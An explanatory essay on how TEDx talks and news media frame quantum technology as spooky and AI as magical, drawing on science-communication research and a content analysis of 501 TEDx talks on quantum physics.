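# Spooky quantum, magical AI: how TEDx talks and news media frame new technologies, and what that does to public understanding

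## Background: quantum technology, AI, TEDx and the idea of a frame

Most people meet quantum technology and artificial intelligence (AI) through talks, news stories and advertising. Quantum technology is the engineering of devices that control individual quantum effects, which appear in matter and light at very small scales. AI, in its current form, is mostly software that learns from very large amounts of text and other data. Writers and speakers often describe quantum technology with words like "spooky", "weird" or "mysterious". They usually describe AI as "magical" or "revolutionary", and with verbs that normally describe a human mind. Researchers in science communication study how common this wording is and how it affects audiences.

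### Superposition, measurement and entanglement

Engineers have relied on quantum physics for decades. *In a State of Superposition* (Meinsma, 2026), a Leiden dissertation on public communication about quantum technology, lists computer chips, lasers and MRI scanners as examples. Physicists place these in a first quantum revolution, which came from understanding quantum effects. In the second, now under way, researchers manipulate those effects directly, and the resulting devices are called quantum 2.0 technology.

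An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. Describing a quantum bit, or qubit, takes two numbers called amplitudes, a for 0 and b for 1. Physicists write its state as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and call it a superposition when neither amplitude is zero. Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel, and this makes superposition different from not knowing whether the bit is 0 or 1. For example, a qubit with a = b = 1/√2 and one with a = 1/√2 and b = −1/√2 each give 0 or 1 with equal probability when measured straight away. If both first go through a standard operation called the Hadamard gate, which replaces a with (a + b)/√2 and b with (a − b)/√2, the first always gives 0 and the second always gives 1. If each qubit had already been 0 or 1 before the gate, the results would still be random. A quantum program has to make the amplitudes of the wrong answers cancel. Popular accounts often say that a qubit is 0 and 1 at the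 same time, which wrongly suggests that a quantum computer tries every answer and reads off the right one.

Measuring a qubit gives either 0 or 1, with probabilities equal to the squares of the two amplitudes. The measurement leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so the original amplitudes are lost and repeating the measurement immediately gives the same answer. The theory does not determine which result will occur in a given run; according to a University of Pittsburgh text on Einstein, the physics leaves several outcomes possible. Measurement does not require a human observer. A detector can measure a qubit, and so can a stray atom that interacts with it, which is a large part of why quantum computers are hard to build. The result of a measurement can also depend on which other measurements are made with it, a property physicists call contextuality.

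Two particles are entangled when their joint state can't be fully described by describing each particle separately. An essay in the science review Inference gives the example of two electrons whose joint state is "up-down minus down-up". Neither electron has a definite spin of its own, but if two people measure them along the same direction, the results are always opposite, however far apart the electrons are. Correlations at a distance can have an ordinary cause. For example, the essay mentions identical twins raised apart, who turn out alike because they have the same genes. Entangled particles have no equivalent of the genes, as a short counting argument shows.

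In a test of entanglement, two entangled photons, or particles of light, travel to two distant polarising filters, each set at random to one of three angles 120 degrees apart. Each photon either passes or stops, and with pairs of the right kind, both do the same thing whenever the angles match. If the source had fixed their behaviour in advance for all three angles, at least two of the three outcomes would have to be the same, so the photons should agree at least one time in three when the angles differ. Quantum theory predicts one time in four. John Bell published the theorem behind this argument in 1964, and in the early 1980s Alain Aspect's group in Orsay, near Paris, measured photon pairs and found that the results matched the quantum prediction. Nobody can use the effect to send a message, because the results on either side look like random noise and the pattern appears only when people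 compare the two records.

### What the devices are for

Quantum computers should beat ordinary ones only at certain tasks. Simulating new materials and medicines is a hopeful example, but factoring, or splitting a large number into its prime factors, is a worrying one. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor efficiently, and RSA, which protects much of the traffic on the internet, depends on factoring being hard. Present machines have already performed calculations that researchers believe ordinary computers cannot match, but Meinsma notes that these seem to be mainly of academic value. Errors are the main obstacle. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reported a failure rate of 0.0005% on Helios, a Quantinuum processor, which suggests that reliable machines may need far fewer qubits than engineers had thought.

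Replacements for RSA exist, including two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, designed to withstand quantum computers. But in December 2026, *Anthropic's AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny* (Eddy, 2026) reported that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had found a theoretical quantum attack on both.

Quantum networks send qubits between places, and their main use would be secure communication, since an eavesdropper who measures the qubits disturbs them. Researchers have linked two quantum devices over 25 kilometres of underground fibre between Delft and The Hague, and the Port of Rotterdam has tested a simpler network for sensitive data. Quantum sensors use the sensitivity of quantum states to disturbance to measure time, gravity and other quantities very precisely. Meinsma describes one that detected a tunnel two metres square, half a metre underground, faster and more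 precisely than existing instruments. Sensors get much less attention than quantum computers, though some are already commercial products.

### Where "spooky" comes from

The word "spooky" goes back to Albert Einstein, who used it to object to quantum theory. In 1935 he and two colleagues argued that the theory gives an incomplete account of physical reality. In March 1947 he told his friend and fellow physicist Max Born that he could not seriously believe in it, because he expected physics to describe what really exists, at each place and moment, without any "spooky actions at a distance" (in German, *spukhafte Fernwirkungen*). Roughly, he reasoned that because measuring one entangled particle lets you predict the result for the other, either the measurement reaches across space and gives the distant particle its property, or the particle had the property all along and the theory leaves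 it out. Einstein found the first option absurd and took the second. He was using "spooky" for a consequence that he thought a sound theory must avoid, not for a technology, since nobody was building devices out of entanglement in 1947.

Born kept taking Einstein's complaint to be about chance, perhaps because Einstein had famously written to him in 1926 that he was convinced God "does not play dice". In 1954 Wolfgang Pauli, another founder of the theory, wrote to Born that Einstein's starting point was realism, not determinism.

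Since then the phrase has become a friendly way to introduce the subject. In a 2012 TEDx talk, which Meinsma quotes at the start of her dissertation, the physicist Krister Shalm mentioned Einstein's "spooky action at a distance" and said he preferred to call it partner dancing at a distance. Six swing dancers then acted it out on stage, with almost 500 more on video.

Tahan (2007), a physicist, proposed in *Spookytechnology and Society* that devices, systems and materials that depend on quantum properties with no classical counterpart be called "spookytechnology". He argued that "quantum" was already overused, since hospitals' MRI departments had been calling themselves "quantum imaging" groups long before anyone designed a scanner around entanglement. "Nanotechnology" had shown that a catchy name draws interest but soon covers everything if it has no firm definition. He acknowledged that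 the new word might feed wild speculation, but answered that "quantum" already did. He also thought an odd word would have educational value because people would ask what it meant. Later critics expect "spooky" to make people feel the subject is not for them. The name never caught on, but an experiment could test whether the word makes people curious or puts them off.

### AI systems and the word "magic"

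Claude, the system behind the attack on the new encryption standards, and the models inside OpenAI's ChatGPT are large language models. Such a model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set the numbers by having the network repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and carry out longer tasks, such as writing software.

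These systems reached a mass public quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2026 it had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. The Free Press Journal (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, gave the company's latest figure as 1.2 billion active users, up 200 million in two months.

AI is called "magic" for a different reason than quantum physics was called "spooky". A user types a request in ordinary language and gets a finished letter or a working program. Nobody wrote down the steps in between, and even the developers can trace them only in part. As with a conjuring trick, people can judge the result but cannot follow how it was produced. Hardly anyone has used a quantum computer, so a listener may have little to go on besides the speaker's wording, whereas many listeners can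 check what a speaker says about AI against their own experience.

### TED and TEDx

TED began in 1984 as a conference on technology, entertainment and design, and is now a nonprofit known for short recorded talks. TEDx, which started in 2009, lets local volunteers hold similar events under a licence from TED. Each event's name joins "TEDx" to its location, and the "x" stands for "independently organized". According to TED's *Programs & initiatives*, people had held more than 13,000 of these events in 150 countries by around 2020.

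The TEDx format matters for how speakers present science. TED asks organisers for talks of less than 18 minutes, typically by one person, and forbids panels and audience questions on stage. Organisers may not pay speakers or charge them. They must record every talk and submit it for the TEDx channel on YouTube, which had 34.8 million subscribers in May 2022. Meinsma, Kristensen and colleagues (2022) chose TEDx for their study, *Is everything quantum 'spooky and weird'?*, partly because speakers there address the public directly. In a newspaper, a journalist selects which of a physicist's words readers see.

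Under TEDx rules, scientific claims should still rest on data that experts have examined. Organisers may withhold a talk that breaks the content guidelines, and TED may add a warning to it or refuse to publish it. But these rules apply to claims, so a speaker can call entanglement bizarre, or say that it troubled even Einstein, without breaking them. The audience does not get to ask what the speaker means by "bizarre".

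### Frames

Research on this kind of wording usually starts from a 1993 definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman. On his account, writers and speakers frame a subject when they pick out certain parts of it and give those parts more prominence than the rest. This promotes a certain view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. A frame works by selection and emphasis, so it need not contain anything false.

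In 2026, for example, the company Alice & Bob estimated that a quantum computer with 22,593 of its "cat qubits", which are designed to suppress one kind of error, could break RSA-2048 encryption in three days (Ivezic, 2026). Nobody has built such a machine. Farkas (2026) put the estimate in a risk frame with the headline *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*. A headline with a progress frame might be "Engineers work out how small a code-breaking quantum computer could be", and one with a spooky frame might be "The effect that haunted Einstein could open the internet's locks in three days".

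All three sentences are based on the same calculation. By Entman's definition, the first presents a security problem, and the obvious remedy is better encryption. The second presents an engineering problem and invites investment. The third mainly sets a mood; it hardly defines a problem and gives the reader little to do except marvel or worry.

Writers disagree this way in practice too. Ball (2026) and Recht (2026) both start from Shor's result. Ball, in *The quantum algorithm that could crack the world*, presents it as a threat to almost all digital security. Recht, in *Cryptopocalypse*, stresses that 32 years later people still use RSA because no quantum computer able to break it exists.

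Meinsma separates frames that appear across many technologies, such as benefit, risk and economic competition, from frames specific to one subject, such as the spooky or enigmatic frame in quantum physics. All of these are emphasis frames, which emphasize different sides of a subject. They are hard to test because a text about risks normally contains different facts from a text about benefits, so if readers disagree, the cause may be the facts. Strictly, a framing effect is only the part of the difference in readers' views that comes from the frame, so a good experiment holds the information as constant as it can.

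### Hype

"Hype" has two meanings in this literature, and studies that use different ones can seem to contradict each other. In the looser sense, a text is hype if its tone is one of grand promises about a technology. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) use a stricter sense in *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of AI in three US newspapers. They call the tone "hype rhetoric", meaning talk of revolutions and breakthroughs, and superlatives in general. For hype proper, they also require a rise in media attention. The rise is relative, so fifty articles a year can qualify if there were far fewer before. If the total volume is also large, they call it "massive-scale hype".

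A single gushing TEDx talk about quantum computers would therefore be hype in the first sense but not the second, and a sudden wave of sober articles would be hype in neither. Some researchers use the word more broadly, to cover dystopian fears as well as utopian promises.

The counterpart is disappointment rhetoric, which presents a technology as falling short of earlier expectations. In a popular model from the consultancy Gartner, hype and disappointment follow a fixed order, from a peak of expectations to a trough and then a plateau of productive use. Critics call it a folk theory. The research that Vicsek and colleagues review found messier patterns, with several rounds of hype and disappointment, competing stories at the same time, and changes in tone that do not match changes in the amount of coverage.

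## Why calling a technology spooky or magical might do harm

Whether calling entanglement spooky does harm depends on what public talks are for. Someone who wants people to know more physics will look for different harms than someone who wants citizens to have a say in how the technology develops. Most critics of this language are philosophers or researchers who study science and society. They argue from historical cases, close reading and general reasoning, and when they wrote, hardly any had evidence of how audiences react.

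### The deficit model and the engagement model

The older ideal of science communication holds that the public lacks knowledge and experts should supply it, which is why critics named it the deficit model. Its supporters usually believe that people oppose a technology because they misunderstand it, and that better explanations will reduce the opposition. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, officially endorsed this ideal in its 1985 report *The Public Understanding of Science*.

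The British dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops cast doubt on that prediction. From 1996 two supermarket chains sold a clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well. Within three years newspapers were writing about "Frankenstein foods", activists were pulling up trial crops, and the big chains were removing GM ingredients from their own products. In 2000 a House of Lords committee described a crisis of trust and called for dialogue with the public. Three years later the government funded GM Nation?, a national debate. Because people who came to open meetings might hold unusually strong views, the organisers also recruited small groups of ordinary citizens. As these people learned more, they became more willing to accept some benefits, especially medical ones, but also more worried about the risks. Many participants distrusted the companies and the government, and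 more facts about genes could not resolve that distrust.

In the engagement model, the public helps discuss and shape science, so experts have to listen as well as explain. Meinsma cites a proposal by Reincke and colleagues that gives experts three roles: sharing information that matters to the audience, learning from the audience, and building a relationship with it. Listening can reveal concerns that experts overlook. In nanotechnology research she also cites, experts worried mainly about health and the environment, while laypeople worried more about social effects such as job losses.

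Policy documents can still follow the deficit model when they use newer terms such as "exchange" with the public. In a set of papers on quantum technology edited by Pieter Vermaas, Christopher Coenen and Armin Grunwald compared German, British and European policy documents. Vermaas (2017) reports in *The societal impact of the emerging quantum technologies* that they suspected this "exchange" might only mean telling laypeople what quantum technologies will be.

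### Three reasons to involve people early

Early involvement is difficult because people know least about a technology's effects while it is young, which is also when they can influence it most. Roberson (2021), who studies responsible innovation, compares the situation of quantum technology to this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. She notes that there were no real-world examples of irresponsible quantum technology to learn from.

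Meinsma and colleagues give three reasons for trying to involve the public anyway. One is that it can improve design. Scientists imagine the uses of their inventions from within their own surroundings, and people in other circumstances can point out what they missed. For example, a farming technology developed in the United States in the 1950s needed a lot of land to be profitable, and more than eighty percent of tomato-growing businesses went bankrupt within five years of its adoption. A public debate followed about whose needs the researchers had served. If small growers had been involved from the start, they could have raised the problem before it ruined them, though the designers might not have listened.

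Another reason is that people who have had a part in a technology's development may resist it less. Some in the industry seem to consider only this reason. In Goethe-Institut's *Interview with Pieter Vermaas*, Vermaas says a question he was asked at a quantum conference showed him that many people there regard the public as a barrier to progress.

The remaining reason is that citizens have a democratic right to express opinions and concerns about developments that will change their lives, whatever those opinions are. Meinsma says this has mostly not happened with AI. Researchers have called for public engagement, but national AI agendas still treat people mainly as users of AI services or as future workers.

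Only the argument from public support treats acceptance as the goal. Suppose that after a TEDx talk a listener reads up on quantum networks and decides to oppose them, because criminals could use them to communicate beyond the reach of the police. Someone who wants public support would consider the talk a failure, but someone who cares about democratic rights would consider it a success, since the listener now has an informed opinion and may act on it. A designer would learn about an objection that the network may have to meet. Many experiments measure whether a text makes readers more positive about a technology, which is an improvement only if the goal is public support.

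### How an enigmatic theory might keep people out

Vermaas makes the best-known case against framing quantum technology as spooky. He argues that people can join a debate about the technology only if they understand it "to a reasonable degree". In his view, when experts present quantum theory as an enigma, listeners conclude that they cannot understand it and so stay out of the debate.

Vermaas traces the first link to the early twentieth century, when physicists presented the older theories as classical and intuitively clear, which made quantum theory look unintelligible by contrast. Their list of puzzles, from Schrödinger's cat to particles that interfere with themselves, makes sense for research because it led to proofs about what any theory of nature must be like, but Vermaas thinks it makes much less sense outside physics and philosophy. Five years later he co-wrote *Quantum Technologies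 and Society* (Coenen, Grinbaum and colleagues, 2022), a manifesto that adds some motives. According to the manifesto, physicists embrace incomprehensibility to claim authority over the subject, popular culture treats it as access to hidden truths, and promoters use it to sell. The manifesto quotes two authors from Toptica Photonics, a laser company, who wrote that fragile quantum properties, "often perceived as counterintuitive or even spooky", are the source of radically new technologies. Finding out whether communicators talk like this often enough to matter would take content analysis, in which coders count such words in a large sample of talks or articles.

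Vermaas says little about the psychology of the second link, but Meinsma suggests that listeners who hear that even Einstein found entanglement spooky may feel they have no chance of understanding it themselves. This is the easiest link to test. Researchers can randomly assign readers a text with or without the enigmatic sentences, then measure their internal efficacy, which is how far they believe they can understand and deal with information on the subject. If Vermaas is right, the enigmatic version should lower it.

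But Vermaas also says that quantum theory is hard to understand because its descriptions are counterintuitive, and removing the word "spooky" does not change that. If people stay away because the subject is difficult, speakers will gain little by dropping the enigmatic language without also changing their explanations.

The third link is the hardest to check. Researchers can ask people whether they would like to join a discussion about quantum technology or, better, invite them to a real one and count who comes. But people may stay out for reasons unrelated to wording. Vermaas wrote in 2017 that researchers, governments and the rest of society were not yet debating quantum technology with one another, so even a confident listener had no debate to join. In a later experiment with Dutch adults by Meinsma's group, the enigmatic frame had no detectable effect on engagement.

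The argument would still matter if it held, because some decisions cannot wait. Vermaas reports that Ronald de Wolf, one of his contributors, warned that it already makes sense to intercept encrypted messages and store them until a quantum computer can read them. De Wolf also feared that a few companies and agencies would monopolise quantum computing, and asked for publicly available machines. Vermaas adds that a secure quantum network might serve only governments, large companies or organised crime, while everyone else's messages became easier to read. People can care about who would gain or lose from these developments without having a view on how to interpret quantum mechanics.

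As a remedy, Vermaas wants philosophers of physics to show how much quantum theory resembles everyday descriptions and technologies. Coenen and colleagues note that transistors also depend on quantum effects, yet nobody finds an ordinary computer mysterious. They want people to hear about entanglement as a resource that solves practical problems, until such terms are part of common culture. But they also want the theory to keep its wonder, because they expect that if its intellectual tradition disappears along with the mystery, pseudoscience will take its place.

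### How much physics the public needs

Leaving out the strangeness may also do harm, a possibility that the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum examined before he co-authored the manifesto. His *Narratives of Quantum Theory in the Age of Quantum Technologies* (2017) describes a newer way of popularising quantum theory, which he calls pragmatic. The speaker goes directly from a simple rule or procedure to a device. For example, two particles that are as strongly entangled as possible cannot also be entangled with a third. If two people share such pairs and check that the correlations are at full strength, they know that no eavesdropper holds a particle entangled with theirs, and they can turn their measurement results into a secret key. The audience learns a use for entanglement without being told what entanglement is.

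This approach assumes that laypeople cannot follow the mathematics, so it is best not to aim for understanding at all. Grinbaum grants that it is efficient but objects mainly that the audience never learns what makes the technology quantum. The story is structured like an introduction to a new application of biotechnology, and the device remains a black box. He adds that such accounts rely heavily on amazement, because a device that does something wonderful without explanation can only impress people. A speaker can therefore present something close to a magic trick without using any spooky words.

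Grinbaum also believes that black boxes are bad for trust. He thinks people judge a new technology partly by judging the scientists behind it, so they need some sense of what a physicist's work is like. Physicists find beauty in the mathematics of quantum theory, and that beauty guides their thinking. Grinbaum calls the task of conveying it without the mathematics "the hard problem of popularization", borrowing from the philosophy of consciousness.

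Grinbaum begins his own attempt at a solution with two glasses of orange juice. If you pour one into the other, only one glass of juice is left, so combining things is not as simple as counting them. He then turns to Greek debates about whether wine and water truly blend, and to the Christian doctrine of *perichoresis*, which holds that the three persons of the Trinity are united without any boundary in space. Entangled particles likewise form a single system even when they are far apart. Schrödinger's cat succeeded as an image partly because people are fond of cats, and Grinbaum hopes old stories can appeal to people in a similar way. He wants them to make quantum technology seem less alien, and not "divine or demonic". Like Vermaas, he wants to stop quantum technology from seeming totally strange, but he disagrees about how to do it.

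The theological comparison looks risky. Few listeners know the doctrine, and linking quantum physics to the Trinity could encourage the mystical readings that the manifesto warns against. Grinbaum admits that the public often finds such parallels disturbing. He gives no evidence that an experience of beauty makes people trust physicists more. Researchers could test that by comparing trust after a pragmatic account and after a richer one.

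De Jong (2025), in *Functional Understanding Of Quantum Technology Is Essential To The Ethical Debate*, agrees with Vermaas that debate requires understanding, but complains that he and others rarely specify which kind. Her example is a small blue device with two buttons, "read" and "write". People who know only this can't discuss its ethics. Learning that it is a duplicator doesn't help much, because they still don't know what it duplicates. Once they learn that it copies the electronic data from one car key to another, they can discuss theft without knowing anything about its circuits.

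De Jong distinguishes three kinds of technological understanding, based on what people want to do. Designers need to know the inner workings, and operators need to know what happens when they press a pedal or a button. Innovators need to know what the device can do so that they can find new uses for it, as engineers did when they used graphics chips to train neural networks. She thinks ethical debate needs this last kind, which she calls functional understanding. It lets people reason about "what if" cases: if a quantum computer can factor large numbers, then someone could read messages protected by RSA. She points out that most people debate cars and smartphones without being able to explain an engine or a transistor.

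Vermaas called on philosophers of physics to make quantum theory understandable. De Jong replies that deep knowledge of the theory does not by itself equip anyone to judge its consequences. This argument also implies that other people need less knowledge of the theory to take part in judging them.

De Jong's comparison with cars has a weakness. People can see what a car does, but they have to take someone's word for what a quantum computer does. Someone who has heard only that it solves problems beyond any supercomputer has a functional description, but a misleading one. Knowing a little of the physics, such as that the amplitudes of wrong answers must cancel, helps a listener see why the machine is useful for some tasks and useless for most. De Jong could reply that a good functional account includes the limits, but the audience would then have to rely on the speaker to be honest about them,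 with little means of checking.

De Jong and Grinbaum also seem to disagree about the facts. She says popular accounts concentrate on physics, and he says accounts of quantum technology skip it. Both could be right, because a speaker can spend five minutes on superposition and then jump to new medicines without connecting the two. Grinbaum's complaint is that popular writers rarely explain every step from the concept to the device, so a talk that defines superposition does not refute him. The three philosophers, Vermaas, Grinbaum and de Jong, do agree on a good deal. With Schmidt, Artaud and others, they wrote *Current and Future Directions for Responsible Quantum Technologies* (2026), which calls for responsibility to be part of quantum development from the start.

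### Benefits, harms and the quantum race

A talk can explain a technology's physics and functions clearly and still leave out most of what a citizen would want to discuss. In *Talking about public good for the second quantum revolution*, Roberson, Leach and Raman (2021) examined the national quantum strategies of Britain, the United States and Canada. They proposed a "public good test" for diversity in research agendas, in social orders and in the networks that connect researchers with society. Roughly, a strategy should leave room for more than one direction of research and more than one idea of who should benefit. According to Gillespie's summary for the Australian research agency CSIRO, *Public good for the second quantum revolution*, Roberson and colleagues found no public good rationale in the strategies and a strong emphasis on an international "quantum race".

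In an article for general readers, Roberson wrote that describing quantum research as a race puts urgency, commercial interests and national security ahead of civic concerns. People who believe they are in a race have a reason to postpone questions about where the research should lead. She and her colleagues urged physicists to consider how quantum research could benefit or harm society, and to talk about more than quantum computers.

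"Quantum supremacy" is the point at which a quantum computer efficiently solves a problem that no ordinary computer feasibly can. Some physicists have replaced "supremacy" with "advantage" because of its colonial and racist associations. In their manifesto, Coenen and colleagues doubt that this does much, because the new word still implies a contest with winners. By the same reasoning, replacing "spooky" with "surprising" may change very little.

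### Enchantment and AI

With AI, critics have the opposite worry, that talk of magic will lead people to expect too much of the technology, rely on it too readily and stop asking who is responsible for what it does.

The idea of enchantment comes from the anthropologist Alfred Gell, who wrote about art as a kind of technology. One of his examples was the carved prow-boards on Trobriand islanders' trading canoes. Trading partners on the shore could not work out how anyone had made something so intricate and credited the makers with magic, which the owners hoped would get them a better deal. Lupetti and Murray-Rust (2024) apply this idea to AI products in *(Un)making AI Magic*. They borrow Gell's notion of a halo, a technical object's power to enchant people who only partly understand how it works. The halo depends on the viewer as much as on the object, so it shrinks as the viewer learns more.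 Designers can also enlarge or reduce it.

Researchers reviewed 52 student projects from two years of a master's course at Delft and derived seven design principles, noting how each one affects enchantment. Some designers borrow metaphors from magic or techniques from stage conjuring, and others show how the technology works. Companies also borrow from magic openly. Runway, which makes AI video software, introduced its products as "AI Magic Tools", and people who write prompts for language models sometimes call the practice spellcasting. Marketing researchers have advised firms to preserve the sense of magic.

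Lupetti and Murray-Rust see two dangers in making AI products seem enchanting. Users may trust a system more than its abilities justify, and then make bad decisions. Enchantment can also hide what lies behind the product, such as poorly treated workers, concentrated power and environmental damage. Lupetti and Murray-Rust would not remove enchantment entirely, because they believe AI designers can do what cartoon animators do, which is to delight audiences without persuading anyone that the characters really think. Their taxonomy helps designers see which choices they are making, but it comes from the designers' side of the process and includes no measurements of how much real users trusted an enchanting product. The claim about misplaced trust therefore rests on argument and earlier research.

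Campolo and Crawford (2020) discuss responsibility in *Enchanted Determinism*. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's view that modern societies had become disenchanted, in that people believe no mysterious forces are at work and that they can, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning, the technique behind current AI, fits this view badly because it is pure calculation, yet experts cannot fully explain why it works. A system may recognise faces without using anything a person would call an eye or a nose. In a 2018 interview, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said of the method's success that "it's still a kind of magic".

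Campolo and Crawford use the term "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents AI systems as beyond scientific explanation yet able to detect the truth about people. Mystery alone would give people no reason to trust a system, and a claim of accuracy would normally have to be backed by reasoning. Combining the two suggests that the system's answer is right and that nobody can be expected to justify it. One of their cases is the attempt to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. A person classified by such a system has no reasoning to dispute, and its designers can say that they don't know how it reached its result.

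Critics of hype usually object that a product does less than advertised. Campolo and Crawford worry more about systems that succeed, at least by the criteria their makers chose, because success makes claims of mystery persuasive. According to *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024), describing AI as magical lets its proponents present themselves as having built something very powerful for which they bear no responsibility.

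Someone can still be responsible for a technology that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is poorly understood, and manufacturers are still liable for them. Experiments could test whether magical language leads people to think that nobody is responsible. Researchers could describe the same harmful error by an AI system in magical and in plain words and ask readers whom they blame. To test whether magical language also leads to misplaced trust, they could measure how often people follow the system's advice when it is wrong.

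### What promises do

Even if enigmatic and magical language left the public unmoved, it might affect people with money and power. Sociologists of expectations study what a promise about the future does now, whether or not it comes true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as looking "at the future" instead of into it. A promise attracts attention, brings in resources and gives scattered people a common plan. Nerlich (2017) quotes the field's founding paper, in which van Lente and colleagues call expectations "performative", meaning that they help produce what they describe. If enough investors believe that quantum computers are coming, they pay for the laboratories that might build them.

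Roberson also told the trade publication The Quantum Insider, in *The Good, The Bad and The Inevitable* (2021), that hype helps new fields get funding and social capital, and that the visions of researchers and companies have shaped beliefs about how close quantum technology is to market. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, extends this to the mass media, where stories about nanotechnology and AI circulate widely. He thinks the popularity of these stories is closely connected with how research is directed and funded.

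For example, the European *Quantum Manifesto* of May 2016 predicted that quantum computers would solve in minutes problems that no supercomputer, present or future, could solve, and warned that Europe must not fall behind. In the same month the European Commission announced a €1 billion quantum programme. The timing doesn't prove that the manifesto led to the funding, but the Commission made its decision long before anyone could check the prediction. Vermaas reports that the physicist David DiVincenzo reviewed the manifesto's claims a year later and expected the work to remain mainly quantum science for some years and perhaps to lead to quite different technologies.

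Brown and Michael also studied what happens when promises fail. They interviewed researchers, surgeons and policy people about how hopes had changed for xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human surgery. Scientists in such fields know that many earlier breakthroughs came to nothing. They still need to inflate their field's promise, but they also need to step in when the rhetoric starts to damage reputations and investment. Coenen and colleagues expect something similar in quantum technology, where exaggerated promises may later cause trouble for the scientists who made them.

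An experiment on readers would not detect this kind of harm, because a few exciting documents can lead a ministry to choose the wrong programme even if the public reads about quantum computers calmly. To find it, researchers would have to follow promises and budgets over many years and separate the effect of the language from the other influences on governments.

### What counts as harm

| Ideal | What counts as failure | Evidence that would show it |
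|---|---|---|
| An informed public (deficit model) | People lack basic facts or believe false ones | Knowledge tests after different versions of a text |
| Public support | People reject or avoid the technology | Attitude surveys, protests, refusal to use it |
| Better design | Developers overlook a group or a harm | Comparisons of projects with and without early public involvement |
| Democratic right | People feel unable to take part, or have no opportunity | Internal efficacy scores, attendance at real debates, changes to decisions |
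| Functional understanding (de Jong) | People cannot work out what a device could do, or for whom | Questions that ask readers to predict uses and consequences |
| Trust through a sense of the physics (Grinbaum) | People see a black box and distrust its makers | Trust in scientists after pragmatic and richer accounts |
| A wide view of the public good (Roberson and colleagues) | Debate covers only races, profits and benefits | Counts of benefits, risks and applications in talks and strategies |
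| Accountability for AI | People over-rely on systems and hold nobody responsible | How often users follow wrong advice, and whom they blame |
| Honest promises | Money and policy follow claims that don't hold up | Long-term comparison of promises, budgets and results |

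## What 501 TEDx talks said about quantum physics

Vermaas and other critics wrote as though experts routinely present quantum physics as an enigma, but nobody had counted how often they do until Meinsma and colleagues studied TEDx talks in a paper published in April 2023. They also checked whether speakers explain the physics behind new quantum devices, mention risks as well as benefits, and discuss quantum computers at the expense of everything else.

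### From 4,427 videos to 501 talks

On 18 May 2021 the researchers searched the TEDx channel on YouTube for "quantum". YouTube's search tool for programmers returns at most 500 videos per search, so they ran twelve searches covering different periods and collected 4,427 videos. Only 1,002 of the transcripts contained the word. The researchers excluded another 22 talks that had no English transcript.

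The researchers read the remaining 980 transcripts and rejected about 450 that had too little to do with quantum physics. Many of these speakers used the word "quantum" only in the phrase "quantum leap" or in a list of sciences. The researchers then removed eight more talks, mostly for poor transcripts or sound, and set aside the 22 talks from 2021 to test their coding rules. The remaining 501 talks date from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT. Searches for the busiest years may have hit the limit of 500 videos, but the researchers probably missed few suitable talks because most search results were irrelevant.

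Quantum physics or technology was the main subject of 236 of the 501 talks (47%), and speakers in half of the talks said "quantum" three times or fewer. Nearly 80% of the talks came from North America and Europe. The researchers classified 192 of the 512 speakers as quantum experts, meaning scientists or heads of organisations in any field where quantum physics plays a role, from quantum computing to string theory. Another 237 were non-experts, including academics from other fields, company managers, artists, high-school students and a shepherd from India. The researchers could not classify the other 83, since a speaker introduced only as a professor of physics, for example, might not work in a quantum field.

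### How far the coders agreed

Whether a sentence presents quantum physics as mysterious, or mentions a benefit, is partly a matter of judgement. To see how much the results depended on the coder, Meinsma and her co-author Sanne Kristensen independently coded the same 76 talks, 15% of the sample. They then compared their answers using simple percentages and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

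α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For example, Meinsma and colleagues report 91% agreement on whether a talk mentioned a risk, but an alpha of only 0.414. These figures fit a tally in which both coders found a risk in 3 talks, only one did in 7, and neither did in 66. In that tally, the coders disagreed on 7 of 76 talks, or about 9%, and 13 of their 152 answers were "risk". If those 13 answers had fallen at random, the coders would have disagreed on about 16% of talks, so alpha is 1 − 0.092/0.157, or roughly 0.41. If risks had appeared in half the talks, random answers would have produced disagreement on about 50%, and the same 7 disagreements would have given an alpha of about 0.82.

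Alpha drops for rare features because coders can agree on most talks just by both answering "no". In the most extreme case, quantum sensors, the coders agreed on 96% of talks, but alpha was below zero. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, and the codes for economic competition (0.319) and social progress (0.382) were also well below it.

Benefits were common, so rarity does not explain the low agreement on them. The coders agreed on only 61% of talks, which for a yes-or-no question means alpha was at most about 0.22. The rule was broad enough to count a claim that quantum computers will solve certain problems exponentially faster than supercomputers, which a coder could easily take for a plain description. The two coders discussed their disagreements and refined the rules, and Meinsma then coded the other 85% of talks alone. They did not measure agreement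 again, so the figure for benefits depends heavily on one person's judgement.

The coders agreed on the spooky frame at least 80% of the time before any discussion. For a feature found in about a quarter of talks, 80% agreement would give an alpha of about 0.4, and 90% would give about 0.7.

### Spooky language

Of the 501 talks, 115 (23%) framed quantum physics as spooky or enigmatic. A talk counted if the speaker used even one such word about quantum physics, one of its principles or one of its applications. The coding rules gave examples such as "creepy", "ghostly", "weird", "cryptic" and "obscure". Calling an atom or dark energy mysterious did not count. Frequent words included "strange", "weird" and "crazy", which are milder than the frame's name suggests.

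Meinsma and Cramer (2024) wrote in *Physicists must consider how they communicate the impact of quantum technologies* that they had expected phrases such as "spooky and enigmatic" to be common, but found them in only 23% of talks. That figure covers talks with any word of this kind, so the word "spooky" itself must be rarer. Even so, someone who watched five of these talks at random would have about a 73% chance of hearing such language at least once.

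Experts used the frame more often than non-experts, 30% against 16%. They also scored higher on nearly everything else:

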